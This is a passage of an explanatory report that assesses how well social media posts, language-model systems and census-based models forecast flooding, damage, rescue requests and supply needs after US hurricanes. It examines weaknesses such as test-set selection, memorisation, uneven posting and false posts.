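The "text-only" version leaves out images but still has tweets, 311 calls and rainfall, so comparing it with the full system shows how much the images help. Adding images nearly halved GPT-5-mini's flooding error, helped Qwen a little and made no difference for the two Gemini models.

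The model with the smallest flooding error had the largest damage error, so an agency would have to decide in advance which estimate mattered more. Xiao and colleagues compare their system with earlier methods using its lowest damage error, 10.09 points, the best result from 16 combinations of model and sources on the test data. This breaks the rule against using test data to choose a model.

### What the tweets added

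The "no tweets" column shows the results when the system ran without the posts. The flooding error rose for every model, by between 4.4 and 7.5 points, even though the system still had rain gauges, 311 calls and aerial images. This is some of the better evidence in the field that posts contain information other sources lack, because the researchers ran the same system on the same places with and without them.

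Overall, the tweets did not help with damage. Removing them from the full system lowered GPT-5-mini's damage error from 14.5 to 12.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better without tweets, Gemini 3 Flash did about the same, and only Qwen did worse. The researchers describe a modest loss for GPT-5-mini without tweets, but that figure comes from a comparison with the text-only version.

Even the flooding result has a weakness. The instructions to the models name Harvey, give the dates of its peak, and say to treat a general tweet about flooding in Houston as confirmation that the ZIP code flooded. The text-only version adds a minimum of 15 per cent whenever such a tweet appears. The instructions were written with knowledge of how Harvey ended, which nobody had on 26 August. Removing the tweets also removed the trigger for assuming a flood, so part of the tweets' apparent benefit may come from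 the instructions. The researchers could test this by giving each ZIP code another one's tweets. If the error barely rose, the local content of the tweets contributed little to the models' accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues didn't run a control with uninformative posts, so nobody knows how well their models would have done from a ZIP code and the word "Harvey". They can't have been relying on memory alone, or removing the tweets would have made little difference. Some of their mistakes point the same way:

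| ZIP code | Area flooded | Estimate | What the tweets described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77026 | 72.3% | 35% | Closed motorways |
| 77056 | 37.7% | 70% | A road turned into a river, and a bayou far over its banks |

In the first area, Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the flooding as if it had stayed near the roads. In the second, vivid posts about a few places led it to estimate that most of the area was under water. A dispatcher who used these estimates to decide where to send boats would have ranked the two areas in the wrong order.

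The researchers also report no simple baseline, such as guessing the same percentage for every ZIP code. If average damage in most ZIP codes was between 5 and 25 per cent, guessing 15 per cent everywhere would be off by at most 10 points in those places, which is about how well the system did.

Even with perfect estimates, a planner couldn't work out which supplies people need. The flood figure measures land, so a ZIP code's percentage can be high because a park is under water, and damage is a poor guide to need. The full system also depends on images from 31 August, so it couldn't have produced its estimates until the peak had passed.

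### Asking a model how sure it is

A dispatcher could use a flawed estimate more safely if they knew which parts to doubt. CrisiSense-RAG prompts the model to give a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each estimate, and its fusion rules use the scores to adjust the weights. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no statistical basis. They recommend that people review any estimate based on little evidence or conflicting sources.

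A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that claims the model rates at 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) tried to obtain such scores for posts about six earthquakes. They gave Google's Gemma 2 each post with the U.S. Geological Survey's automatic estimate of the earthquake's impact. The model rated how plausible the post was from 1 to 5, and how confident it was in that rating from 0 to 100. The researchers asked three times, with different amounts of randomness, and averaged the answers.

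Many of the confidence scores were 100. Douglas and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident when asked to state how certain they are. They count it as a success that the ratings varied. They measure the variation with entropy, which is zero if every post gets the same rating and 2.32 bits if the five plausibility ratings are equally common. The results ranged from 0.89 to 1.82 bits. But ratings chosen at random with equal probability would score close to 2.32, so variation alone doesn't show that the ratings mean anything. The researchers didn't check whether the posts were true, and they leave hurricanes to later work.

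Their method could also give low ratings to the posts a planner most needs to see. In March 2025 an earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise in Bangkok, while the rest of the city had little structural damage. Douglas and colleagues point out that a true report of the collapse might look implausible beside a regional estimate. A post about one badly hit street in a town with little expected damage might look implausible for the same reason.

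A model can also indicate uncertainty by declining to answer. Grok 4.3 correctly declined to draw a graph from the uninformative Harvey posts, but it drew one from equally uninformative posts about Irma.

Xiao and colleagues suggest running their system several times, with different samples of the retrieved documents or different models, and using the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. This would reveal estimates that depend on one or two tweets, but not errors that all the runs share, such as those caused by an instruction to assume flooding or by memory of the same news coverage. To find those, the researchers would have to compare the stated uncertainty with the actual errors, using the flood data they already have.

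### Testing on a storm the model has not read about

The surest way to rule out the possibility that a model remembers a storm from training is to test it on one that happened after its training data ended. *DisImpact* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) is a partial example. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort 59,294 posts about Hurricanes Francine, Helene and Milton into categories of impact. The model's knowledge cutoff is August 2024, according to Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash*, and the first of these storms formed on 9 September 2024, so the model couldn't have learned about them in training. Its labels matched the human consensus on 91 per cent of a sample.

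The model only labelled posts. To check the results against an official record, Yao and colleagues combined the labels into a weekly index of social impact, covering topics such as distress and recovery, and compared it with FEMA's Public Assistance funding. The index had a correlation of 0.44 with funding three weeks later, which they take as evidence that posts reveal emerging needs before the money arrives. But the data cover only about 13 weeks, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.80. They tried seven time shifts, and the correlation within the same week was −0.31. Public Assistance mostly pays governments for work such as clearing debris and repairing roads, so it's an odd measure of what households lack. Posts asking for water, food or shelter, about 4 per cent of the total, belong to a separate index that they didn't compare with FEMA's figures.

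Hurricane Isaias would allow a stricter test of GPT-5.5 because it came ten months after the model's cutoff. A researcher could give the model the posts available two days before landfall and score its forecasts of requests for water or food against 211 calls and FEMA applications. The researcher would also need to run the model once without posts and once with uninformative ones, and keep web search off throughout. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that later material gets past date filters because the dates on web pages are unreliable, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives examples of search engines letting it through.

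If GPT-5.5 did worse on Isaias than on an older storm, that wouldn't prove it had been relying on memory. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that none of them could have memorised. Four still did better on the earlier questions, because a model's general knowledge goes out of date as events move away from its cutoff. They recommend comparing the change with that of a second model that hasn't read about either event. Gemini 2.0 Flash could play that part for Milton and Isaias. The errors below are invented, in percentage points:

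| | Milton, 2024 | Isaias, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, trained before both | 16 | 18 | +2 |
| GPT-5.5, trained between them | 8 | 14 | +6 |

The extra 4 points would be a rough estimate of how much memory had lowered GPT-5.5's error on Milton. The method assumes that without memory both models' errors would have changed by the same amount, and Zhang and Stadie warn that a control model that is too weak can make leakage look larger than it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash is much weaker than GPT-5.5, and Google already lists it as deprecated, so a pair of open models that researchers can keep would be better. Researchers would also need more than two storms, because one may simply be harder to predict than another.

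A live test would avoid most of these difficulties. The researcher would publish the model's forecasts before the next hurricane made landfall and score them once the calls and applications came in. Neither the model's training data nor its instructions could then reflect how the storm ended.

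## Who posts, who stays silent, and which posts are false

A live test would stop a language model from relying on memory, but its input would still be limited to what people managed to post. Someone trapped by a flood may have no signal or no account, and the person who posts about them may be 200 miles away.

### Rescue requests during Harvey

*Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) analyses 1,865 rescue requests that people posted on Twitter during Harvey. The researchers could map 824 unique requests. About half of the requests either lacked the information rescuers needed or left out the hashtags and accounts that would have brought them to rescuers' attention. Some people posted on behalf of someone else, but the researchers didn't count how many.

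These requests cover only a small part of the emergency. *Use of Twitter in disaster rescue* (Mihunov, Lam and colleagues, 2020) reports that Harvey led to more than 17,000 rescues. If three people were waiting at each of the 824 places, the requests would cover about 2,500 people, or one for every seven rescues.

Of the 824 requests, 41 per cent came from areas that FEMA's maps class as having minimal flood risk. A planner who relied on those maps alone would have missed many of the people asking for help. The maps could still have helped predict who would ask for rescue. If, for example, 80 per cent of residents lived in minimal-risk areas, the other 20 per cent would have sent 59 per cent of the requests, and a person in a mapped flood zone would have been nearly six times as likely to ask for rescue as someone elsewhere.

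### Were the people who posted the people in need?

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2019), in *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey*, found that communities with more tweets about the storm were generally better off. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, however, found that more rescue requests during Harvey came from communities that were poorer and more exposed to flooding.

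Both findings can be true, because people who don't need help also tweet about hurricanes. Phone location data, which don't depend on anyone posting, support the pattern in the rescue requests. The neighbourhoods Harvey hit hardest were mainly low-income and minority ones, according to *Measuring inequality in community resilience to natural disasters using large-scale mobility data*. A model that counts all storm tweets could therefore favour the wrong neighbourhoods, and counting only rescue requests is more likely to identify those that need help.

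The people who asked for rescue may still have differed from most of their neighbours. In January 2019, Mihunov and colleagues surveyed 195 people who said they had asked for rescue on Twitter during Harvey.

| | Survey respondents | Houston residents |
|---|---|---|
| Own their home | 81% | 43% |
| Household income above $50,000 | 70% | 50% |
| Finished high school | 96% | 78% |
| White and Hispanic | 17% | 45% |
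| Don't speak English | 3% | 10% |

Part of the gap probably comes from geography. Many of the comparison figures describe the city of Houston, but the survey covered 374 ZIP codes in Texas and Louisiana, including suburbs where more people own homes. The respondents also belonged to a paid online panel, whose members may differ from the average Twitter user.

The panel provides a rare estimate of the share of people in need who post. Of the 402 members who needed rescue, 195 (49 per cent) asked for it on Twitter. All 402 had Twitter accounts, so the share among everyone who needed rescue must have been much lower.

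Even the 49 per cent is hard to believe. The 195 were 11 per cent of the panel members affected by Harvey. At that rate, about 22,000 of 200,000 Twitter users in the flooded area would have asked for rescue, far more than the 1,865 requests in the other study. That study may have missed many tweets, but some panel members may also have exaggerated or misremembered what they did 17 months earlier.

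The survey is more useful for identifying the obstacles people faced. Only a quarter of respondents used a hashtag in their requests, so a researcher who collects tweets by hashtag, as Nguyen and colleagues did for their map of needs in Houston, could miss most requests for help. Nearly three in ten didn't know whether their tweets had reached anyone who could rescue them. Most also tried other channels. Of those who called relatives or friends, 65 per cent got help that way, compared with 43 per cent for Twitter and 38 per cent for 911. One stranded family could therefore appear in several records, and its tweet could stay online long after it had been rescued.

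Some of the same researchers then tested whether a model trained on such requests treats communities fairly. Mihunov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest*, evaluated a model that predicts an area's rate of rescue requests on Twitter from its social and environmental conditions. They used three standard criteria:

- **Independence:** predictions don't differ systematically between groups.
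- **Separation:** areas with the same actual rate get similar predictions, whichever group they belong to.
- **Sufficiency:** areas with the same prediction have similar actual rates, whichever group they belong to.

The researchers checked nine measures of social vulnerability and internet access and found no obvious bias, apart from a minor problem with sufficiency for housing and transport. But the "actual rate" in these tests is the rate of requests on Twitter. Suppose people in poor areas were half as likely as others to tweet when they needed rescue. The model could predict half as many requests there and still pass the second and third tests, because its predictions would match the tweets. To detect that bias, the researchers would need a record of rescues that didn't come from Twitter.

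*Leveraging Twitter to gauge evacuation compliance*, a study of Hurricane Matthew in 2016, notes that Twitter users are more often urban, male and white than the population, and that Twitter does not supply their age, sex or race. Researchers can correct a survey for this kind of imbalance because they know these details about their respondents. A few people also write most of the posts. If one person posts 25 times about an empty supermarket, counting posts gives 25 reports, so it is safer to count people.

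### When the worst-hit places go quiet

People who lose power or a phone signal may stop posting just when they need help. John Taylor, a professor at Georgia Tech, raised this problem for forecasters in the university's *Silence to Sound* (2018): "what about areas where people are saying nothing where they were before?"

Samuels (2020), in *Mind the Gaps*, set out to answer it. The dissertation includes *Silence of the Tweets*, an article that Samuels wrote with Neda Mohammadi and Taylor. They used about 1.1 million geotagged tweets from nine areas that Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Nate struck in 2017. They divided the areas into hexagons of 10 square kilometres, measured normal posting over the six weeks before each storm formed, and calculated how far posting in each hexagon departed from normal:

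deviation = (posts during the storm − average posts in normal weeks) ÷ standard deviation in normal weeks

Suppose people in each of two hexagons normally post 20 times, with a standard deviation of 5. During the storm, people in one hexagon post 30 times and people in the other post 10 times, so the deviations are +2 and −2. A model that ranks hexagons by bursts of activity puts the quiet one last. Samuels and colleagues also tried ignoring the sign, which ranks the two equally.

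Posting fell slightly in most hexagons and rose sharply in a few. In Houston, the total number of tweets peaked on 26 and 27 August, the same days that posting was below normal in the most hexagons, so a citywide count would have hidden the quiet areas.

The researchers then compared both measures with FEMA's inspections of damaged buildings. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how similarly two lists order the hexagons.

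| | Ignoring the sign, day before landfall | Ignoring the sign, worst day | Keeping the sign, worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Beaumont | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| Florida Keys | 0.39 | 0.32 | −0.31 |
| Miami | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| Fort Myers | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| Tampa | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Jacksonville | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Biloxi | 0.08 | 0.18 | −0.17 |
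| Mobile | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

When the researchers kept the sign of the change in posting, more damage tended to go with less posting in seven of the nine areas, though the correlation was statistically significant in only four of those. This is a serious problem for any method that treats a burst of tweets as evidence of damage, including the one Kryvasheyeu and colleagues proposed after Sandy. The correlation was usually somewhat stronger when the researchers ignored the sign, and they conclude that models should account for both rises and falls in posting.

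However, most of the correlations are weak, and the first column suggests that damage wasn't the only cause. In the Keys and Mobile, the correlation was higher the day before landfall than on the day itself, before the storm had done most of its damage. In the Keys, people had probably left. Population may also explain part of the pattern. Posting can fall further, in standard deviations, where people normally post a lot, and Samuels and colleagues scored each hexagon by its most damaged building. A hexagon with more residents would therefore tend to have more room for posting to fall and a greater chance of containing a destroyed house. Comparing hexagons with similar populations could test this.

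Posting in the Keys almost stopped, falling from a normal 200 to 500 geotagged tweets a day to a low of seven or eight, or one for every 10,000 residents. A planner couldn't tell from that count whether residents had evacuated or were still there with dead phones.

Samuels cites a case from Sandy in which silence did coincide with danger. Half of the deaths in New York occurred in an area with relatively little social media activity. The dissertation also examines who went quiet in Houston during Harvey, using 13 measures of vulnerability such as poverty, disability and lack of a car. Vulnerability contributed heavily to the loss of tweets during the storm, but there was no such loss in normal weeks. Normal posting from poor neighbourhoods before the storm would therefore have given researchers no warning that those neighbourhoods would go quiet.

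### Maria and the missing tweets from Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's electricity grid and knocked out 89 per cent of its mobile phone towers, according to *Local information sources received the most attention from Puerto Ricans* (Emery, Niles and colleagues, 2021). People drove around looking for a signal, and dozens of cars would pull over at the few spots on the motorway that had one.

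Emery and colleagues looked for accounts that had sent geotagged tweets from Puerto Rico on 20 or 21 September, the day of landfall and the day after. They found 93. More than three million people lived there, so even ten times as many accounts would have been fewer than one for every 3,000 residents.

Meanwhile, people elsewhere were posting heavily. Over 30 days, the researchers collected about five million tweets in English and Spanish that contained words such as "Puerto", "Rico" or "hurricane", from a 10 per cent sample of all public tweets. English tweets spiked on 30 September after President Trump criticised the mayor of San Juan. A model that treated the spike as a rise in need would have been wrong, because people were reacting to a political argument.

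The content of the posts was still somewhat informative. The word "agua" (water) became more common after the storm among accounts on the island or connected to it. But the researchers found those accounts by starting from the 93 users and adding everyone who had mentioned or retweeted them. Many of the people they added may have been relatives abroad or journalists, whose mentions of water don't show which town lacked it.

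Samuels had also planned to include Puerto Rico, but dropped it because an unusually high share of the tweets after landfall appeared to carry false locations on the island. Counting tweets without checking their locations would have suggested activity there when there was almost none.

### How a count sends water to the wrong county

The invented example below has three counties with 100,000 residents each. People in Harbor post a lot, people in Pine post little, and the storm has cut the phone network in Cape, where need is greatest.

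| | Harbor | Pine | Cape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that need water | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| All posts on a normal day | 800 | 200 | 400 |
| All posts today | 800 | 200 | 40 |
| Posts asking for water today | 40 | 20 | 10 |

A planner has 80 truckloads, enough for 100 households each, and can divide them in several ways:

| Truckloads according to | Harbor | Pine | Cape |
|---|---|---|---|
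| Number of requests | 46 | 23 | 11 |
| Requests per normal post | 23 | 46 | 11 |
| Requests per post today | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Actual need | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Using the raw count, the planner sends most of the water to the county that needs it least. Correcting for normal posting rates puts Harbor and Pine in the right order. Such large differences in posting rates are realistic, since Samuels found that people in Houston normally wrote nearly five times as many geotagged tweets per resident as people in Biloxi. But the correction doesn't fix the estimate for Cape, because its normal posting rate was measured when the phones worked.

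Dividing by today's posts gives the right answer here only because, in this example, the network failure was equally likely to silence anyone in Cape. Samuels's findings on vulnerability suggest that real outages don't affect everyone equally. If the people who needed water were more likely to lose their signal, the 40 posts might include 2 requests instead of 10. Cape would then have the same ratio as Harbor, and the planner would send the two counties equal amounts. With so few requests, one more or less would also change the estimate by half.

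The planner would also have to check whether anyone was still in Cape. If most residents had evacuated, the number of posts would have fallen just as far, and 50 truckloads would be far too many. Outage maps and phone network data can show that people may be cut off, and evacuation traffic data can show roughly how many left. A sudden drop in posts is therefore a good reason to send someone to check, but it can't show how much water people need.

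Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Is Visible*, try another way to deal with towns that have few posts. They train their model partly on examples from towns with similar incomes, housing and hazard risk, and add data on how people moved. They tested it on posts from 29 Florida communities around the time of Hurricane Helene, and it classified people's sentiment with an F1 of 0.76. The borrowed examples helped most where local posts were scarce. The approach might give a planner a sensible first guess about needs in a town with few posts, but it can't reveal a collapsed bridge there if nobody in a similar town has posted about one.

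### Where a post comes from

Only 1 to 2 per cent of tweets carry location data, according to *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*. At that rate, if people in a county with ten ZIP codes post 1,000 requests, each ZIP code will have one or two geotagged requests on average, too few to rank the ZIP codes.

When a post has no geotag, researchers often use the location in the user's profile. Users type this in themselves, and it is usually no more precise than a home city. During an evacuation, they may be far from that location. If a driver from Tampa posts about empty gas pumps in Wildwood on the way north, a model that uses profile locations would count the complaint in Tampa and miss the shortage in Wildwood. Samuels excluded profile locations from the damage study, which made the remaining locations more reliable but limited the study to the small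 minority of people who geotag their tweets.

To locate a post, Ma and colleagues use its geotag if it has one, then ask a language model to infer the place from the text, and use the profile last. This order suits their aim of learning how people in a place feel, but it could give the wrong location for requests made on behalf of others. If a woman in Dallas tweets her parents' Houston address to request a rescue, her geotag and profile both point to Dallas, and only the text shows where help is needed. A system for finding needs should therefore look for an address in the text first.

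Posts from newer platforms can be even harder to place. For MASH, their collection of posts about the 2024 storms, Yao and colleagues used a post's own location data where available and otherwise searched the text for the name of a US state. This showed that most of the posts they could place came from Florida and North Carolina, but relief agencies already know which states a hurricane hit.

### Rumours and invented posts

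The same collection shows how common false claims were during Helene and Milton. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each post with web search results and labelled it false if authoritative sources contradicted it.

| | Reddit | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 74% | 70% | 77% |
| False | 7% | 18% | 18% |
| Impossible to verify | 19% | 12% | 5% |

The share of false posts peaked at around 40 per cent while the hurricanes were striking, then settled at about 20 per cent. Such a change could mislead a model that counts posts. With 80 true posts a day, the total would be 100 if 20 per cent of posts were false and about 133 if 40 per cent were, even if conditions in the area were the same.

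These figures cover every kind of claim about the storms, so they don't show how many requests for help were false. Posts about deaths and injuries were most strongly linked to false information. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether false posts changed the apparent need for any supply.

Automatically removing false posts would risk removing true ones too. If a woman posts that her street has had no water since morning, a web search will probably find nothing, and the model should label the post impossible to verify. If the utility's website still lists service as normal, the model may label the post false. A filter that kept only confirmed posts would discard the reports that officials hadn't yet heard, which planners want most.

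AI makes false posts a bigger problem because anyone can use it to produce a convincing picture of a flooded street in seconds. A system that reads images as well as text might count the picture as evidence of damage. Several different pictures of the same invented flood would also get past software that removes copies, and could look like independent reports.

Rumours can also change what people do. *Flooding the Zone*, Stein's case study of Helene's effects around Asheville, North Carolina, reports that false claims about FEMA aid, available shelters and evacuation orders caused confusion and slowed the recovery, but it doesn't measure by how much. If people believed a rumour that they weren't eligible for aid, they may not have applied, and the official count of applications would then understate need.

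While false claims about the Asheville area circulated online, many people there had no connection and could not post corrections or requests. They organised relief by going door to door and set up more than 100 water stations across the city. Some of the best information about who needed water was available only in person.

### Models trained on 2017 tweets

Harvey, Irma and Maria dominate this research partly because Twitter data were cheap and plentiful in 2017. Since X ended free academic access in 2023, researchers have had to pay for its data or get data elsewhere. Ma and colleagues obtained X posts through Brandwatch, a company that sells access to social media data, whereas MASH has no posts from X. Two teams can therefore study Helene without using any of the same posts, and if their results differ, it will be hard to tell whether the model or the platform is the cause.

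Deleted posts also make studies harder to repeat. To protect users' privacy, Yao and colleagues publish only the identification numbers of the posts in their dataset. Other researchers have to download the posts again and can't recover any that people have deleted. Someone who posted a home address while asking for rescue has a good reason to delete the post afterwards, so requests for help may disappear faster than other posts.

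The move to other platforms most affects models that estimate a quantity from the number of tweets. In Khare and colleagues' equation for fuel, Miami's average of 81 shortage tweets a day during Irma raised the predicted number of empty stations by 27 per cent. If half of those drivers now complained on TikTok instead, the same shortage would produce about 40 tweets a day and raise the prediction by only 13 per cent. A researcher could adjust the equation, but would first need records of shortages from a recent storm to work out how much each tweet should now raise the prediction.

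Classifiers trained on old tweets may miss requests on other platforms, where posts are written differently. The average Reddit post in MASH has 119 words, so a request may be hard to find in a long account of someone's week. On TikTok, the request may be in the video but not the caption. For example, a woman may hold up an empty insulin box and name her street in a video captioned only "day 4".

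## How relief agencies plan supplies, with and without posts

Emergency managers already work with posts that are patchy, hard to locate and sometimes false. Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025), in *Engage and Mobilize!*, surveyed emergency managers between March and September 2022 and later interviewed 11 of them. Of the 153 people whose answers they analysed, 47 per cent worked in the United States, 36 per cent in Portugal and the rest in other European countries. About half worked for a town, city or county agency.

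### What emergency managers do with posts

More than three-quarters of the respondents said their agency used social media daily or weekly, but much of that use is to inform the public, which made up a third of the purposes they named. Monitoring posts during an incident made up 24 per cent, and continuous monitoring less than 20 per cent. These seem to be shares of all the purposes named, so the share of agencies that monitor posts may be higher.

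The survey also asked how valuable social media could be for four kinds of information. Most respondents chose "very high" for the extent of a disaster, its impact and what other agencies were doing, but not for what victims needed. Purohit and colleagues suggest this is because feeding and sheltering people is a specialised job, whereas almost everyone in an emergency needs to know how far the damage extends. Another possible explanation is that respondents had found posts unhelpful for judging needs, but the survey can't distinguish between the two.

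The ratings may be too high. The question was about what social media "could" provide, so people were rating its potential. They volunteered through professional mailing lists and LinkedIn, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. They also answered before X ended free academic access to its data in 2023.

Thirty-six per cent of respondents chose a lack of staff or management support as the most critical barrier to using social media in an emergency operations centre, and 29 per cent chose unverified information. Staff shortages are plausible, since over 60 per cent of the answers about job roles described people doing more than one job.

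Five of the 11 people interviewed mentioned that it is hard to tell where a post came from. One county planner's team replies to people to ask for their location, but many don't want to give it to the government. Another county official worried that an agency with an account on only one platform might seem to favour one political party.

### Seeing a flood and ordering water

Most of the uses the interviewees described help an agency understand what is happening. A meteorologist valued videos because they show how deep the water is and whether it is entering houses. The county planner used pictures and videos to find many more flooded places than people had reported. After Hurricane Melissa, analysts in Jamaica mapped photos of blocked roads that residents had sent by WhatsApp, according to Esri, which sells mapping software.

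One reliable photo of a blocked road is enough for a planner to reroute a truck. To order water, the planner has to know how many people lack it, for how long, and how much is already on its way, and even many photos of empty shelves don't provide those numbers.

Volunteers have come closer to using posts to direct aid. After the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria, the volunteer group VOST Portugal located people who were asking for help on social media so that emergency services could reach them. This helps people who have already posted, but it doesn't forecast how many others will need help.

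### Planning from the track, the population and past storms

Without using posts, a planner can estimate demand from the storm's forecast path, the number of people living along it and the share of similar households that needed help in earlier storms.

The population figures are easy to get. The US Census Bureau has a free tool, OnTheMap for Emergency Management, that gives the population, housing and workforce of areas affected by hurricanes, as GovExec (2026) describes. For past demand, a FEMA presentation by Chandran (2024) compares aid applications with the wind and storm surge that a hurricane produced. It counts both the buildings and the applicants at each depth of surge, so a planner could calculate what share applied and use it for the next storm:

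expected applications = sum over all depths of (homes at that depth × share that applied in past storms)

The figures below are invented.

| Forecast surge | Homes | Share that applied before | Expected applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 feet | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 3 to 6 feet | 4,000 | 20% | 800 |
| Over 6 feet | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

Homes with the shallowest water are the least likely to need aid, but they produce the most applications because there are so many of them. Chandran also notes that the areas with less than 3 feet of surge were more populated. The presentation uses surge reconstructed after the storm, so a planner using a forecast instead would make larger errors.

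FEMA already makes similar estimates. Before Hurricane Ian reached south-west Florida in 2022, the agency's mapping office modelled which homes the storm might damage, and responders used the results to judge how many families would need help and where, according to Esri.

### Medical supplies in place before Isaias

Relief agencies can put some supplies in place before a storm forms. Direct Relief placed emergency medical stocks with 72 clinics and other healthcare providers before the 2026 hurricane season, as Burkholz (2026) reports in *Gulf Coast Hurricane Threat*. Each stock holds wound dressings and treatments for conditions such as diabetes, asthma and infections, and can supply 350 patients for 30 days.

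| Date in 2026 | Time before landfall | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 June | More than four months | Direct Relief stocked the 72 providers |
| Tuesday 6 October, evening | About three days | It announced that 14 facilities in the forecast cone already held supplies |
| Friday 9 October, evening | – | Isaias made landfall |

Direct Relief originally chose providers in places where hurricanes are common. Posts couldn't have guided that choice, because it was made before the storm formed. When Isaias approached, 14 of the 72 stocks were inside the cone, with enough for about 4,900 patients. The drawback is that the other 58 were outside it, though they remained available for other storms.

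Medicines for long-term illnesses suit this approach because the number of people with diabetes near a clinic hardly depends on the storm. Having the medicines on site also helps when roads are hard to use. After landfall, floodwater covered roads in Destin, and police in Pensacola told people to stay off streets strewn with debris, according to the Associated Press' *Isaias makes landfall as hurricane, hammering US Gulf Coast with powerful winds* (2026).

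Posts might be more useful for deciding which clinic to restock first, but only if they add information that Direct Relief doesn't already get from its providers. It keeps in touch with them during a storm and asks what they need. With 14 facilities to check, staff could phone every one in a morning.

### Predicting rescues from census data

Rescue teams can't phone every household, so they have more reason to want a prediction. Researchers at North Carolina State University have built a model that predicts which neighbourhoods are most likely to need search and rescue in the first 48 to 72 hours after a hurricane. It uses census data to find people who would struggle to leave and federal flood insurance data to find areas at risk of flooding, according to NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026).

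*Human-Centered Machine Learning for Interpretable Disaster Response Strategies* (Leavitt, 2025) tests a model that predicts whether anyone in a census tract (an area that typically holds a few thousand people) asked for rescue during Harvey. The model uses census figures on poverty, cars, disability, age and family structure, along with data on storm surge. The request data came from the Cajun Navy, a group of volunteers with boats. Of the 1,165 tracts studied, 513 had at least one request and 652 had none. The lead researcher, Patrick Leavitt, is a Coast Guard officer who described an earlier version of the work in a master's thesis.

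Leavitt compared a dozen methods and chose a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the tracts with a series of questions, such as whether a tract has more than 200 single-parent households. To test the model, Leavitt divided the tracts into ten groups and made predictions for each group after training on the other nine.

The model was right for 65 per cent of tracts. Predicting no requests in any tract would have been right for about 56 per cent. Leavitt argues that this baseline is unrealistic, because it would mean searching nowhere, and prefers to compare the model with searching everywhere, which would be right for about 44 per cent. The model's ranking of tracts matters more for setting priorities. Given one tract with a request and one without, the model ranks the tract with the request higher about 70 per cent of the time, while chance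 would give 50 per cent.

The thesis is unclear about which kind of mistake the model makes. It gives a "Type I" error rate of 0.231, but the methods chapter treats Type II errors as missed tracts, and the discussion chapter treats them as wasted searches. Working back from the accuracy gives two very different results:

| If 0.231 is the share of | Tracts with requests that the model found | Tracts without requests that it flagged |
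|---|---|---|
| Quiet tracts wrongly flagged | 50% | 23% |
| Tracts with requests missed | 77% | 44% |

A rescue coordinator might accept the second model but would hesitate to use one that missed half the tracts where people asked for help.

Population could also explain part of the model's success. Many of its inputs are counts, such as the number of unemployed people, and these tend to be higher in tracts with more residents. Suppose every household had the same 1 in 3,000 chance of sending a request. A tract with 1,000 households would have a 28 per cent chance of at least one request, and one with 3,000 would have a 63 per cent chance, even if their residents were equally vulnerable. Leavitt could check this by testing a model that uses only the number of households.

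All the tracts come from one storm, and Leavitt used the same tracts to choose the method and its settings, so 65 per cent is probably optimistic for a new hurricane. Leavitt also mapped likely rescues for a hypothetical storm around Wilmington, North Carolina, and presents the map as evidence that the model works elsewhere, but there were no actual rescues to check it against.

Another possible weakness of the newer model is its flood insurance data, which may add little in a storm like Harvey if they mostly reflect FEMA's flood zones. Feng, Shao and Lin (2022), in *Social-Geographical Patterns of Rescue Requests During Hurricane Harvey*, found that requests rose with poverty and actual flooding but had no correlation with those zones.

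### What a forecast from posts has to beat

A forecast from posts has to improve on a census model, even though that model is modest. Responders can run the census model before the storm arrives, and it still works when the phone network fails. If posts don't improve on its forecast, an agency that is short of staff has little reason to collect and check them.

Researchers could have the census model pick the 100 tracts most in need of a search, first without posts among its inputs and then with them, and count how many tracts in each set had requests. In Leavitt's data, 100 tracts chosen at random would include about 44 with requests. Researchers should repeat the comparison every few hours, because the census model might do better alone on the first night and posts might help more by the second day.

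The Cajun Navy's requests would be a poor record for this comparison because they came from a self-reporting tool, which Leavitt acknowledges people had to know about and be able to reach. A network failure would also stop both the requests and the posts, as with 211 calls. Records of rescues by fire crews or the Coast Guard would be fairer. They would also show how many people needed rescue, whereas Leavitt's model treats a tract with one request the same as a tract with 50.

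### A filter for disaster reports

A tool from Texas A&M University is meant to reduce the work of reading posts. It uses a language model to sort them by disaster type, by whether they are informative and by the kind of humanitarian information they contain, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026). An emergency manager could, for example, view only requests for aid. The team hopes to turn the tool into an assistant that staff can question during a disaster.

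The researchers tested it on hand-labelled posts from several disasters. As with HumAID, this test measures only whether the model agrees with the labels.

As of November 2026, more than two years after *CrisisSense-LLM* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described the tool, nobody had used it in a live disaster. If it works well, it could ease the staff shortage that emergency managers named as their biggest barrier, but managers would still have to verify the posts and find out where each one came from.

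### Trying a forecast during a storm

Nguyen and colleagues, Khare and colleagues, and Chen and Ji all analysed posts after the storms had ended, so none of them ran the kind of live test suggested earlier for language models.

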